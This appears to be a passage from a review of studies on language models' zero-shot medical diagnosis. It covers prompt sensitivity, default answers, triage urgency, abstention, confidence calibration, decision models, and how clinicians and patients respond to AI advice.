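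Models can also revise a bad first guess. Bao and colleagues describe a patient with pain under the right ribs whose gallbladder had recently been removed. On the history alone, Decision2Care gave a probability of 0.89 to cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gallbladder, and only 0.05 to the true cause, a blood clot in the lung. As the system ordered tests, the probability of a clot rose to 0.45 before a chest scan and 0.96 after it. This case was chosen as an illustration, but the diagnoses also improved across all 546 admissions. The true disease was at the top of the list 71.4% of the time on the history alone and 93.3% after the tests.

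### A default answer

A model that gives nearly the same answer to every case looks stable when an irrelevant detail changes, but it fails when a relevant one does. Zhang and Beheshti tested this with their 680 pairs of notes in English, Chinese and Japanese, drawn from four test sets. Each pair has one faulty note and one sound note. In one example, the faulty note lists the bacterium *Streptococcus pneumoniae* as the cause of an infection, and the sound note lists *Haemophilus influenzae*.

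The task is to detect errors in a note, so the model checks a conclusion someone else wrote instead of producing its own diagnosis. The planted errors also include wrong treatments and drugs, not only wrong diagnoses. A model that misses a wrong diagnosis in a note might still produce the right one if given only the symptoms and test results. The results are evidence about whether a model responds to a decisive detail, and only indirectly about how well it diagnoses.

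Random guessing would get both notes right in 25% of pairs, and 13 of the 15 open models scored below that. The exceptions were Qwen 3 32B, at 28.0%, and UltraMedical 70B, at 25.7%. A score under 25% doesn't by itself mean that a model can't tell the notes apart. Gemma 3 4B scored lowest, at 4.6%. It flagged 94.2% of the faulty notes and cleared only 7.2% of the sound ones, so it answered "error" almost regardless of the text.

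This habit raises F1. On the larger English test set, the three models with the highest F1 (Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B) also had the three lowest both-correct rates. On the Chinese and Japanese sets, too, no model was in the top three on both measures. Two models were in the top three on both in the second English set, so choosing by F1 doesn't always lead to the wrong model.

Zhang and Beheshti also asked each model to quote the part of the note that was wrong, then looked at the pairs in which a model had flagged both notes. On the larger English set, the quotation from the faulty note matched the planted error 69% of the time, compared with 12.6% for a sentence picked at random. In 38% of these pairs, the models quoted the relevant sentence as wrong in both notes. In the example above, that would mean rejecting *Streptococcus* in one note and *Haemophilus* in the other.

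Zhang and Beheshti interpret this as a failure of judgement, not of attention. That is plausible, but the prompt may have produced some of the effect. It gave the diagnosis, treatment and organism as examples of what errors concern, and it required the models to quote the wrong words or answer "no". A model that tends to answer "yes" would probably quote the sentence that names the organism, even if it had detected nothing odd about it. Zhang and Beheshti acknowledge that prominent medical terms may account for some of the matches.

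A model's default answer can change with the wording of the prompt. When instructed to prefer "no error" in doubtful cases, seven of the 15 models went from flagging most notes to clearing most of them on at least one test set. The instruction changed which notes the models got wrong but didn't make them much better at telling notes with errors from notes without them.

*Reliability-Oriented Multilingual Orthopedic Diagnosis* contains an even plainer case in Zephyr-7B, one of three open models that sorted notes into categories such as spine, hip and bone. Its accuracy was 20.28% in both Hindi and Punjabi. A model that gave every note the same label would score about 20% if the test had five equally common categories. However, the paper describes six categories with 1,000 notes each, for which such a model would score 16.7%. One category may have been left out of the test by mistake.

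### Dependence on language

Zhang and Beheshti report that the default answer also changes with the language. The table gives the share of notes that contained an error and, below that, the share that four of their models flagged, averaged over the prompts and settings.

| | English (larger set) | English (smaller set) | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with an error | 52% | 50% | 50% | 64% |
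| Gemma 3 4B | 94% | 98% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50% | 78% | 41% | 57% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 50% | 60% | 36% | 69% |
| UltraMedical 8B | 42% | 55% | 32% | 27% |

The paper singles out Qwen 3 8B for flagging too few notes in Chinese and too many in Japanese. But 64% of the Japanese notes contain an error, so flagging 69% of them is close to right. The model still chose poorly which notes to flag, with a both-correct rate of 16.1%. UltraMedical 8B is a better example, since it flagged the fewest notes in the set with the most errors.

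The test sets in the columns differ in source and kinds of error as well as in language. Llama 3.1 70B flagged 50% of the notes in one English set and 78% in the other, a bigger gap than between the Chinese and Japanese sets. To isolate the effect of language, researchers would need to translate the same notes and test the models on every version.

The orthopaedic study has the same limitation and others. It used notes in English, Hindi and Punjabi from a hospital in Pakistan and partner hospitals in India. On a test with equal numbers of notes in each category, the three models' accuracy ranged from 19% to 31%. Language had no consistent effect, as the model listed as DeepSeek Open did best in Hindi and Mistral 7B in English.

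Accuracy was much higher, between 47% and 66%, on about 45,000 notes per language with the hospitals' natural mix of conditions. Two models did worse in Punjabi than in English. Zephyr had slightly higher accuracy in Punjabi (59.1% against 58.3%) but a lower F1, so the paper's statement that all the models did worse in Punjabi is not true of accuracy.

The improvement from the first test to the second is puzzling. Zephyr's average recall in Hindi (the share of each category's notes that it labels correctly, averaged over the categories) rose from 20% to 60%, although the researchers drew the notes for both tests from the same collection. A larger share of notes from the categories a model favours can raise its overall accuracy, but not its average recall. The prompt, the program that read the replies or the method of averaging probably differed between the tests. The paper also describes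 the language models' calibration as unstable but gives no calibration results for them. Its evidence that these models are worse in some languages is therefore weak.

### Too little urgency

For a health worker in a small clinic, deciding where to send a patient may matter more than naming the disease. *IyawoBench v2.0* (Gabriel and Olawuyi, 2026) tested three models on 200 invented patients with fever, based on statistics from 1,200 real visits to 19 primary health centres in Nigeria. Each model had to choose between treating the patient at the centre, referring them that day and referring them immediately. Half the patients had emergencies such as meningitis or sepsis.

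Gabriel and Olawuyi had previously counted an emergency as safe if the model didn't keep the patient at the centre. All three models scored 100% on that lenient measure. On a strict measure that counts only "refer now" as correct, Llama 3.1 8B scored 23%, because it answered "refer today" for the other 77 of the 100 emergencies. The lenient measure treats both answers as safe, so a program that answered "refer today" for everyone would also score 100%.

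The counts below follow from the percentages in the paper.

| Model | Emergencies referred now | Moderate cases: right / too urgent / not urgent enough | Mild cases treated at the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 of 100 | 5 / 51 / 4 | 21 of 40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 of 100 | 5 / 34 / 21 | 31 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 of 100 | 31 / 0 / 29 | 38 of 40 |

The two larger models identified every emergency, but they also recommended immediate hospital referral for most moderate cases, which could overwhelm a hospital with few beds. Llama 3.1 8B never chose "refer now" for a moderate case. Its errors may come partly from misjudging medical urgency and partly from a tendency to avoid the most urgent label. The test used one prompt for all three models, so rerunning it with reworded options, such as "within the hour" and "before tonight", would help separate these explanations.

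Other reasons for caution are that both researchers work for the company that runs a triage system in these clinics and that the patients are synthetic. The summary also contradicts the paper's definitions by listing Llama 3.3 70B as a model that downgrades emergencies, although the model referred all 100 immediately. None of this affects the count of 77, which comes directly from the answers.

Hager and colleagues found a similar pattern in treatment. The models they tested reliably recommended removing an inflamed appendix but rarely recommended surgery for a bowel perforated by diverticulitis, which is an emergency.

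### Which failures recur

The most widely supported finding is that diagnoses change with the order or wording of the input. This appears in Hager's work with Llama 2, Zhu's work with Qwen2.5, the consultations with rearranged evidence, and Zhang and Beheshti's tests of models under two prompts. The size of the effect ranges from a couple of points for Decision2Care to 19 points for Qwen2.5-14B, so a figure from one system can't be assumed to hold for another.

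Some models also tend to give the same answer whatever the case, though the answer differs between models. Gemma 3 4B flagged nearly every note, while the small Qwen model that Dasula and colleagues tested on kidney injury almost always answered "no". Such a habit can look cautious or careless depending on which cases the test includes. A model that refers everyone would do well on a test made up only of emergencies, as would a model that refers no one on a test made up only of mild cases.

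Several studies have found early commitment, but they measured it differently. Missing tests and consultations that end too soon are fairly direct evidence, while incomplete differentials are weaker evidence. Under-triage of emergencies is less general. In the Nigerian test, only the smallest model under-triaged emergencies, and when Fraile Navarro and colleagues examined the reported failures of ChatGPT Health, the under-triage rate depended heavily on the form of the answer. The language effect is the least settled of the five, because neither study of it compared the same notes across languages.

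## Do better models, prompts or training remove the failures?

A hospital that finds one of these failures can switch to a better model, change the prompt or train the model further. Any of these might reduce the number of wrong diagnoses, or make the model's confidence a better indicator of which diagnoses are wrong. Most studies of these remedies measure only one of the two effects, and a remedy that achieves one often leaves the other unchanged.

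### Newer and larger models

Open models that fit on a single graphics card have become much more accurate. Munim and colleagues gave models 207 radiology cases published in 2025. Each case included the patient's history, a written description of the scans and a list of diagnoses to choose from.

| Model | Weights | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | Closed | 89.4% |
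| Gemma 4 31B | Open | 86.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | Closed | 84.5% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | Open | 84.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 83.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | Open | 81.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Open | 80.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Open | 76.3% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about five points, so the ranking of models with similar scores is unreliable. Still, a 31-billion-weight model did at least as well as DeepSeek-R1, which has more than twenty times as many weights. Munim and colleagues call the smaller models "on-device" and estimate the memory each would need at four bits per weight. But they ran these models through online hosts, so the accuracy of the compressed versions is untested.

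The paper also classes 87% of the errors as "clinically plausible" alternatives. This category covers wrong diagnoses from the list supplied with the case, so almost any wrong answer would fall into it. The more useful finding is that only Qwen3.5 9B and 27B gave answers that were off the list or unrelated to the case.

The study scored only whether the diagnosis was right, but its results also show that agreement between runs can be a misleading measure of confidence. Gemma 4 31B gave the same answer in all three runs of every case, including the 28 it got wrong, so this measure would have assigned full confidence to every error.

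The newest open models score close to the best closed models on examination questions. In October 2026, Freyer and colleagues tested 15 configurations of ordinary language models on 1,273 questions from MedQA, a public collection of US licensing questions. GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model, answered 95.0% correctly, and the best closed model, GPT-6.1 Sol, answered 96.9% correctly. Some of these questions may have been in some models' training data. Raising the reasoning effort of three models changed their accuracy by less than 1.5 percentage points, and one became slightly less accurate.

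The difference between models is larger when one detail decides the case. In Zhang and Beheshti's paired notes, GPT-5 mini got both notes right in 42% of pairs, compared with 24% for the best open model. GPT-5 mini's F1 was only 0.66, about the same as that of the three open models that got the fewest pairs right, so the improvement would not have been visible from F1, the usual score.

GPT-5 mini still fails most pairs. Its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 0.69, which implies that it gave the same answer to both notes in more than half of pairs and got both wrong in only about 4%. When its answers differed, it was therefore usually right about both notes.

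Increasing model size alone helped less. The both-correct rate, averaged over four test sets, rose from 10.2% for Llama 3.2 3B to 20.0% for Llama 3.1 70B, but the 70B model scored one point lower on Chinese notes. Qwen 3 8B (12.1%) did worse than Qwen 3 4B (17.0%), though the 32B version reached 28.0%.

### Step-by-step reasoning

Asking a model to reason before it answers, the easiest remedy to try, often makes its performance on clinical text worse. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compared a prompt that asked for the answer alone with one that asked for step-by-step reasoning first, using 95 models and 87 tasks in nine languages. The reasoning prompt lowered the average score of 82 models. GPT-4o lost 3.5 points and DeepSeek-R1 lost 2.1, while weaker models generally lost more. None of the 13 models that improved gained more than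 2.2 points.

Wu and colleagues' result seems to contradict that of Aali and colleagues, who found that step-by-step reasoning raised average scores by nearly five points. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. Many of Wu and colleagues' tasks require a model to extract exact items from a record, and a long explanation gives it more chances to depart from the text. The drop in performance was larger when the reasoning was longer, and smaller when the reasoning kept to the medical concepts in the note. Those are correlations, and harder cases also produce longer reasoning. But case difficulty can't explain the overall drop, because the researchers compared both prompts on the same cases.

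They also had OpenAI's o3 check the reasoning on three hospital-record tasks, one of which used Hager and colleagues' abdominal patients. o3 found unsupported claims in 7.7% of GPT-4o's explanations and 25.4% of Llama 3.3 70B's. A clinician who reviewed a sample noticed that models sometimes treated past conditions as current. That error would matter for the young man with abdominal pain if his note mentioned an appendicitis treated years ago.

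Reasoning that a developer has trained into a model is a different matter. Qwen3 8B has a built-in reasoning mode that users can turn on or off. With the answer-only prompt, it averaged 40.0 with the mode on and 33.9 with it off. Asking for steps in the prompt lowered both scores. (The averages combine accuracy with measures of text overlap, so they aren't shares of correct diagnoses.)

### An option to decline

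*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models decline to answer when a question lacks essential information. It used four versions of each examination question: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one from which GPT-4.1-mini had deleted key details, and one with both changes. Unlike replacing the correct option, deleting details removes information.

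They measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, which produces a set of possible answers instead of one. In its simpler form, the set contains every option whose probability is high enough:

$$C(x)=\{y : p(y\mid x)\ge 1-\hat q\}$$

The researchers use a separate batch of questions to choose $\hat q$ so that the set includes the right answer about 90% of the time. For example, if $\hat q$ is 0.9 and a model gives appendicitis a probability of 0.7, Crohn's disease 0.2 and two other conditions 0.05 each, the set contains appendicitis and Crohn's disease. A larger set means more uncertainty.

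Adding the option to abstain generally enlarged the sets more than deleting key details did. This may be partly because a fifth option is one more candidate for the set and can take probability from the others. But the comparison also suggests that the models' uncertainty depended more on the answer options than on the missing facts.

Models still abstained far too rarely when given the option. Human annotators judged that abstaining was right for 77.55% of a sample of questions with missing details, but the model abstained in only 13.16% of those cases. Of the abstentions it did make, 71.43% were justified. The sample was probably small, since these percentages fit 38 of 49 questions, 5 of 38 warranted abstentions and 5 of 7 actual abstentions, but missing 33 of 38 is still a serious failure.

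Solved examples, step-by-step prompts and larger models made little difference to abstention, and Qwen's reasoning mode slightly reduced it. In Dasula and colleagues' kidney study, solved examples raised accuracy but also raised confidence in both right and wrong answers.

### Medical models and their general counterparts

Medical training usually helped on Zhang and Beheshti's paired notes, but MediPhi 4B was an exception. The last two columns of the table below show the approximate number of pairs per hundred that each model got right, minus the number it got the wrong way round, calculated from the published sensitivity and specificity.

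| General / medical model | Both correct, general | Both correct, medical | Surplus, general | Surplus, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B / MedGemma 4B | 4.6% | 15.0% | 1.4 | 5.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B / MedGemma 27B | 10.2% | 23.1% | 6.2 | 17.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B / UltraMedical 8B | 14.6% | 20.0% | 5.4 | 8.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B / UltraMedical 70B | 20.0% | 25.7% | 15.0 | 20.5 |
| Phi-4-mini / MediPhi 4B | 12.7% | 10.7% | 4.5 | 2.8 |

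MedGemma 27B was better at telling the notes apart, since its surplus rose by 11 points. The small MedGemma's both-correct rate rose by about 10 points but its surplus rose by less than 4, so most of its gain came from no longer answering "error" to almost everything.

Medical training doesn't help with every task. On Wu and colleagues' 87 tasks with the answer-only prompt, UltraMedical 70B averaged 33.4 and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 39.1, although UltraMedical did better on the paired notes. MedGemma 27B was less than a point ahead of Gemma 3 27B. A clinic can't assume that a medically trained model will do better on its own notes.

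### Fine-tuning for the task

Training on the diagnostic task gives larger and more consistent gains in accuracy. Munim and colleagues fine-tuned two open models on 1,895 older radiology cases, with explanations written by a larger model from the same family. Accuracy rose from 80.7% to 86.5% for gpt-oss-20b and from 84.1% to 87.9% for Qwen3.5 35B. The fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b also used a more elaborate procedure to produce its answers, so training may not account for all of its gain.

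The Qwen result shows that a better average can hide new mistakes. Fine-tuning corrected 13 cases, but the net gain was about 8, so the model must have got roughly 5 cases wrong that it had previously got right. The training cases also included diseases closely related to two rare diseases that only the fine-tuned model recognised. This is a valid way to improve, but it may not help with rare diseases that are absent from the training set.

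Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, tried to improve both the models' diagnoses and their warnings that a diagnosis is uncertain. They fine-tuned four open 70-billion-parameter models on 17,057 hospital notes annotated against diagnostic criteria, and called the resulting models ConfiDx. About half the notes in the dataset were uncertain, meaning they didn't contain enough evidence to meet the criteria for the disease.

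Without fine-tuning, the models diagnosed only 20% to 22% of the test notes correctly. Fine-tuning raised that by more than two-thirds, but many diagnoses were still wrong. It improved recognition of uncertainty far more, from a score of 0.057 for the best untuned model to between 0.594 and 0.658 for the fine-tuned ConfiDx models.

The improvement partly carried over to diseases that weren't in the training data. On these, ConfiDx's diagnostic accuracy was 26% to 29%, and its average score for recognising uncertainty was 0.471, compared with 0.046 for the untuned models. Tests on notes from a second institution gave a similar uncertainty score, 0.497.

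Untuned models that scored near zero probably still had some ability to recognize when evidence was missing, since similar untuned models averaged 0.40 on published case reports, and large commercial models averaged 0.52. Zhou and colleagues also varied the training data. A model trained on a tenth of the notes scored 0.147 on uncertainty. When they expanded a tenth of the original notes to the full number of training examples, the model scored 0.533. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from training on more examples of the task, including what counts as "uncertain", rather than from covering a wide range of patients.

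Doctors working with ConfiDx recognised uncertainty 10.7% better than doctors working alone. This gain is much smaller than the model's own improvement, but more relevant to a hospital.

### Training the confidence score

A researcher can also leave the diagnoses alone and train only the confidence. Li, Shung and Stadie do this with a method called SuffiCE. They divide each case into sections, such as the history, the physical examination and the scans, and show a model different combinations of them. For each combination, they collect ten answers and calculate the share that are right, $\hat p$. They then fine-tune a copy of the model so that the probability $c$ it assigns to "answer now", rather than "seek more information", matches that share. The training minimises

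$$\mathcal{L}=-\hat p\log c-(1-\hat p)\log(1-c)$$

If four of the ten answers were right, this is lowest when $c$ is 0.4. The copy estimates the confidence and the original model still makes the diagnosis, so the method can't correct a wrong answer.

The table gives results for Qwen3.8-27B on the four abdominal diseases studied by Hager and colleagues and on free-text diagnoses from MedQA. The Brier scores compare confidence with the share of ten answers that were right, and lower scores are better.

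| Confidence | Abdominal: Brier | Abdominal: AUROC | MedQA: Brier | MedQA: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model | 0.112 | 0.770 | 0.174 | 0.772 |
| Probability of "answer now", untrained | 0.127 | 0.788 | 0.143 | 0.744 |
| The same, rescaled | 0.099 | 0.788 | 0.126 | 0.744 |
| SuffiCE | 0.080 | 0.857 | 0.091 | 0.826 |

The third row uses Platt scaling, which fits a curve that turns a model's raw scores into more realistic ones. This improves the Brier score but can't change the AUROC, because the cases stay in the same order. A doctor using the scores to decide whom to recheck first would still start with the same patients. SuffiCE also improves the order.

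In one MedQA case, a two-day-old boy is vomiting bile and hasn't passed any stool. He has Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells. From the history alone, Qwen3.5-9B was right in two of ten attempts, but its confidence without training was 0.96. Adding an X-ray raised its success to four in ten and its confidence to 0.99. SuffiCE gave 0.50 and 0.51 for these two stages, then 0.97 once the biopsy had confirmed the diagnosis and the model was right every time. Its confidence was still too high for the history alone, and barely rose with the X-ray even though the success rate doubled.

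The wider results have the same limitation. Li, Shung and Stadie measured how closely changes in confidence followed changes in success as evidence was added. On the abdominal cases, none of the four models had a correlation above 0.47. The test also covered only 60 patients, and the model chose among the same four diseases it had trained on.

Training on several versions of each case appears to be essential. A copy of the model trained only on complete records did worse on every measure, presumably because it had learned which cases are hard but not how to recognize missing evidence.

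Another approach is to build the confidence score from the evidence. Ren and colleagues compared 27 existing methods, found that none worked well on all their data, and proposed MedConf. The model suggests a diagnosis, and the software retrieves a description of that disease from medical references. The model then marks each typical finding as present, missing or contradicted, and a weighted sum of the marks gives the confidence score. For a note that said only "abdominal pain since last night", most of the findings expected in appendicitis would be missing, so the score should be low.

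MedConf did best on all three datasets with both models tested. With Llama 3.1 on synthetic dialogues, its AUROC was 0.129 higher than the average of the 27 methods, but that average includes some very weak methods, so its lead over the best of the 27 is smaller. Unlike SuffiCE, MedConf needs no further training, but it depends on the reference text, so a correct diagnosis could get a low score if the patient has an unusual form of the disease.

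### Decision models

By autumn 2026, several developers offered "decision models", which choose from a list instead of writing text. A user supplies a document, a question and the permitted answers, and the model returns a probability for each answer. For the young man with abdominal pain, it might return 0.82 for appendicitis, 0.09 for Crohn's disease, 0.04 for a kidney stone and 0.05 for "insufficient information".

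In *Osler*, Balachandran (2026) describes how two open medical versions work. The model reads everything in one pass and scores each option's code, and the software converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Osler-9B lacks the component that generates words, so it can't explain its answer or give a diagnosis that isn't on the list. The format allows up to 255 options.

This removes the parsing failures and ambiguous wordings that complicate zero-shot tests, but it doesn't make the answers true. The company TypeSafe advertises its decision model, JEV, as free from hallucinations, but Freyer and colleagues explain that this means only that the output always has the required format. A decision model also can't decline to answer unless that is one of the listed options.

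Decision models were mostly less accurate than ordinary language models in Freyer and colleagues' comparison. The 13 decision models answered 67.7% to 89.1% of the MedQA questions correctly, while the 15 ordinary configurations answered 78.3% to 96.9% correctly. The decision models were faster and cheaper. JEV, for example, typically answered in a third of a second and cost less than three cents per thousand questions.

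Their probabilities helped flag wrong answers, with AUROCs from 0.766 to 0.901. JEV got 149 of the 1,273 questions wrong, but only 15 of those wrong answers had a probability of 0.90 or more. A doctor who rechecked every answer below that cut-off would review 396 answers, almost a third of the total, and could catch the other 134 mistakes. If the doctor had time for this and spotted every mistake, JEV would leave 15 errors, fewer than the 40 left by accepting all of the more accurate GPT-6.1 Sol's answers without review.

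The same cut-off isn't equally safe for every decision model. Among answers with a probability of at least 0.90, JEV was wrong 1.7% of the time and Solar Decide Flash 12.8%. Kev 4B, the least accurate model overall, gave few such answers but was wrong on only 3.0% of them. JEV's probabilities also varied slightly when the researchers repeated a question, so an answer near the cut-off could pass on one run and go to a doctor on the next.

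Rescaling a model's probabilities can improve calibration on some questions and worsen it on others. Balachandran rescaled Osler-9B's probabilities using a separate set of development questions. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.108 to 0.023 on outside medical questions. On newer questions, drawn from trial registries, drug labels and research papers, it rose from 0.017 to 0.090 because the model became underconfident. The rescaling didn't change the model's chosen answers in either case.

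Balachandran also found that fine-tuning on hospital records could damage other abilities. An early version improved greatly on tasks from MIMIC but lost 4.2 points on the outside medical questions. Its accuracy on long lists of diagnoses fell to 0.4%, because options after the 26th have two-letter codes, which the training had hardly ever used. In Osler-9B, changes to the training largely removed the loss on the outside questions, but accuracy on the long lists recovered only to 44.5%.

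A hospital may not need a special model to get these probabilities. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, restricted 11 ordinary open models to a fixed list of labels and calculated the probability of each label from its tokens. Confidence scores from this method had average AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.77, compared with 0.57 to 0.66 from asking the same models for their confidence or sampling repeated answers. The choice of method rarely affected accuracy.

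The best of these set-ups, which used Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 9B, roughly matched JEV on accuracy and AUROC but were generally less well calibrated. The texts were banking queries, film reviews and other non-medical material, so the result needs repeating on clinical notes. Freyer and colleagues' data can't be used for this because they asked the ordinary models only for an answer, without a confidence score.

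### Which failures are left

The failures most clearly due to the zero-shot set-up are those that training on the task removes without a larger model. Untuned models rarely produced the exact list of diagnoses that a hospital had recorded, and rarely labelled a note "uncertain" as ConfiDx defines the term. Both improved several-fold with training, partly because the models learned what the researchers wanted. The set-up also partly explains why stated confidence is weak, since SuffiCE and Cook and Song got better warnings from models of the same kind by reading probabilities instead of asking the models to give their confidence as a number.

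The most extreme failures come from small or old models. Gemma 3 4B reports an error in almost every note, but larger models do this much less. In the radiology test, only two of the smaller models gave answers unrelated to the case. Hager and colleagues found a wide accuracy gap between Llama 2 and doctors, which is also largely due to the model's age. A clinic that still runs a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024 can remove many errors by replacing it.

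Other failures have persisted despite every remedy tried so far, though in milder forms. GPT-5 mini often gave the same answer to two notes that needed different ones. Models with an explicit option to abstain usually guessed when essential facts were missing, and even the best decision model assigned probabilities above 0.90 to some wrong answers. Zhang and Beheshti's paired notes would be a hard test for GLM-5 or GPT-6.1 Sol, whose examination scores are too high to show much about whether these weaknesses remain.

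## What can these studies show about safety in care?

A wrong diagnosis in a test hurts nobody. For a model's mistake to hurt a patient, someone has to see it, believe it and act on it, nobody can catch it in time, and the wrong care has to do damage. Zero-shot studies measure how often the model makes the mistake. The rest of the chain needs other evidence:

$$P(\text{harm})=P(\text{error})\times P(\text{acted on}\mid\text{error})\times P(\text{not caught}\mid\text{acted on})\times P(\text{hurt}\mid\text{not caught})$$

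Seeing and believing the answer are folded into acting on it here.

Readers easily mistake how often a model is wrong for how much harm it causes. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes a study in which ChatGPT answered incomplete questions like those people ask when diagnosing themselves. Expert and lay reviewers both judged only 31% of 94 answers correct. According to the review, this shows only a potential to mislead, because the study didn't measure misdiagnosis or delayed treatment.

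### Patients asking for themselves

The formula also leaves out the harm that occurs when a model can produce the right answer but the patient never gets it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happened often in a randomised study at Oxford. In the study, 1,298 UK adults read invented scenarios describing conditions from a common cold to a bleed around the brain, chose a level of care, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. Three groups each used one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly web searches and health websites.

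When given the whole scenario in a zero-shot prompt, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models named one less than 34.5% of the time, worse than the control group, and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time, about as often as the control group.

In the transcripts, GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in only 65.7% of its conversations, compared with 94.7% when it had the full scenario. Users often left out necessary information, as in the opening messages of 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. Users also had trouble choosing among the suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of which were correct, and the conditions users finally listed were correct only slightly more often.

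The scoring may explain part of the gap, because an answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list. People listed only 1.3 conditions on average, and a model may have listed more. But the scoring can't explain the drop within GPT-4o's own conversations. The models date from 2024 and the participants weren't ill, so the exact figures may not hold for a worried patient using a current chatbot.

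Simulated patients are a poor substitute for real people in these tests. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and its results on each scenario didn't predict those of real people. Results also depend on how the simulated patients are scripted. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, six models did about as well in conversation with ordinary simulated patients as with a single prompt, but much worse when the patients showed cognitive biases.

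### Doctors shown wrong advice

Doctors are better placed to spot a mistake, but wrong advice sways them too. The tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and overlook the evidence against it is called automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered judging AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions.

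Physicians given faulty suggestions put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for those whose suggestions weren't faulty. About 70% of participants chose to look at the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether faulty advice was worse than none. Doctors would also probably stop using an assistant that was wrong half the time.

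Wrong AI suggestions may mislead clinicians more when they already trust the system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms beside suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct. When later ones were wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

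A more natural test used mistakes a model actually made. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians in dermatology answer questions alone, then again after seeing a system's answer with citations. The system ran on Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model, and searched guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

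In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the system was wrong. Physicians abandoned their correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a citation supported the system's answer, but in only 2 of the other 25. The citations may not have caused all of this difference, because physicians who already found the wrong answer plausible may also have read the citation more generously. The system was wrong in about 12.5% of all 736 decisions, but its errors led physicians to abandon a correct answer in only 2.3%.

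Other doctors have resisted wrong advice much better. Dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* kept their own correct answer 85.6% of the time when the AI was wrong. But when they were wrong and the AI was right, they adopted its advice only 10% of the time, so they also missed most of the benefit. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of a specialised model, with 120 wrong predictions among 5,264 readings. Only 12 readings met the paper's strict definition of harm from adopting an error.

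Underuse has limited the benefits of language models too. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, in which those with access to a model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unassisted group. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a later trial in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, but again they didn't clearly beat the AI alone.

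Physicians' adoption of a chatbot's output is harder to detect in real consultations. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by physicians who had received a chatbot's report on the patient with notes by physicians who hadn't. A classifier could barely distinguish the two groups of notes, which the paper calls compelling evidence against direct adoption. This result is fair evidence against wholesale copying, but a few copied mistakes among hundreds of notes would hardly affect such a test.

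### Does a warning change what people do?

A low confidence score protects a patient only if it makes the reader more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with prepared answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw a bar showing the model's uncertainty, based on its self-reported confidence. These participants became less sure of their own answers, but their accuracy didn't reliably improve.

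More detailed displays of uncertainty didn't help. Highlighting uncertain words, based on token probabilities, made people agree with the model more often. Showing uncertainty for each reasoning step led them to do fewer web searches and check fewer links. The researchers deliberately kept the scores as the methods produced them, including overconfident ones, so better-calibrated scores might have worked better.

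Wording may matter more than numbers. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, while an impersonal phrase about uncertainty was less effective. *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) found little effect of tone in a survey of 115 people, who tended to find chatbots confident even when the replies were tentative. Between 11% and 36% of respondents rated each of five inaccurate replies as accurate. The survey is weaker evidence than the experiment because it didn't vary tone and accuracy independently, and no clinician checked which replies were accurate.

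General warnings can lower people's trust in chatbots without helping them identify which answers to check. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), messages about risk lowered people's trust in chatbots for health information but didn't make them more confident about deciding when to use one. That confidence averaged 3.85 out of 5 with a message and 3.97 without.

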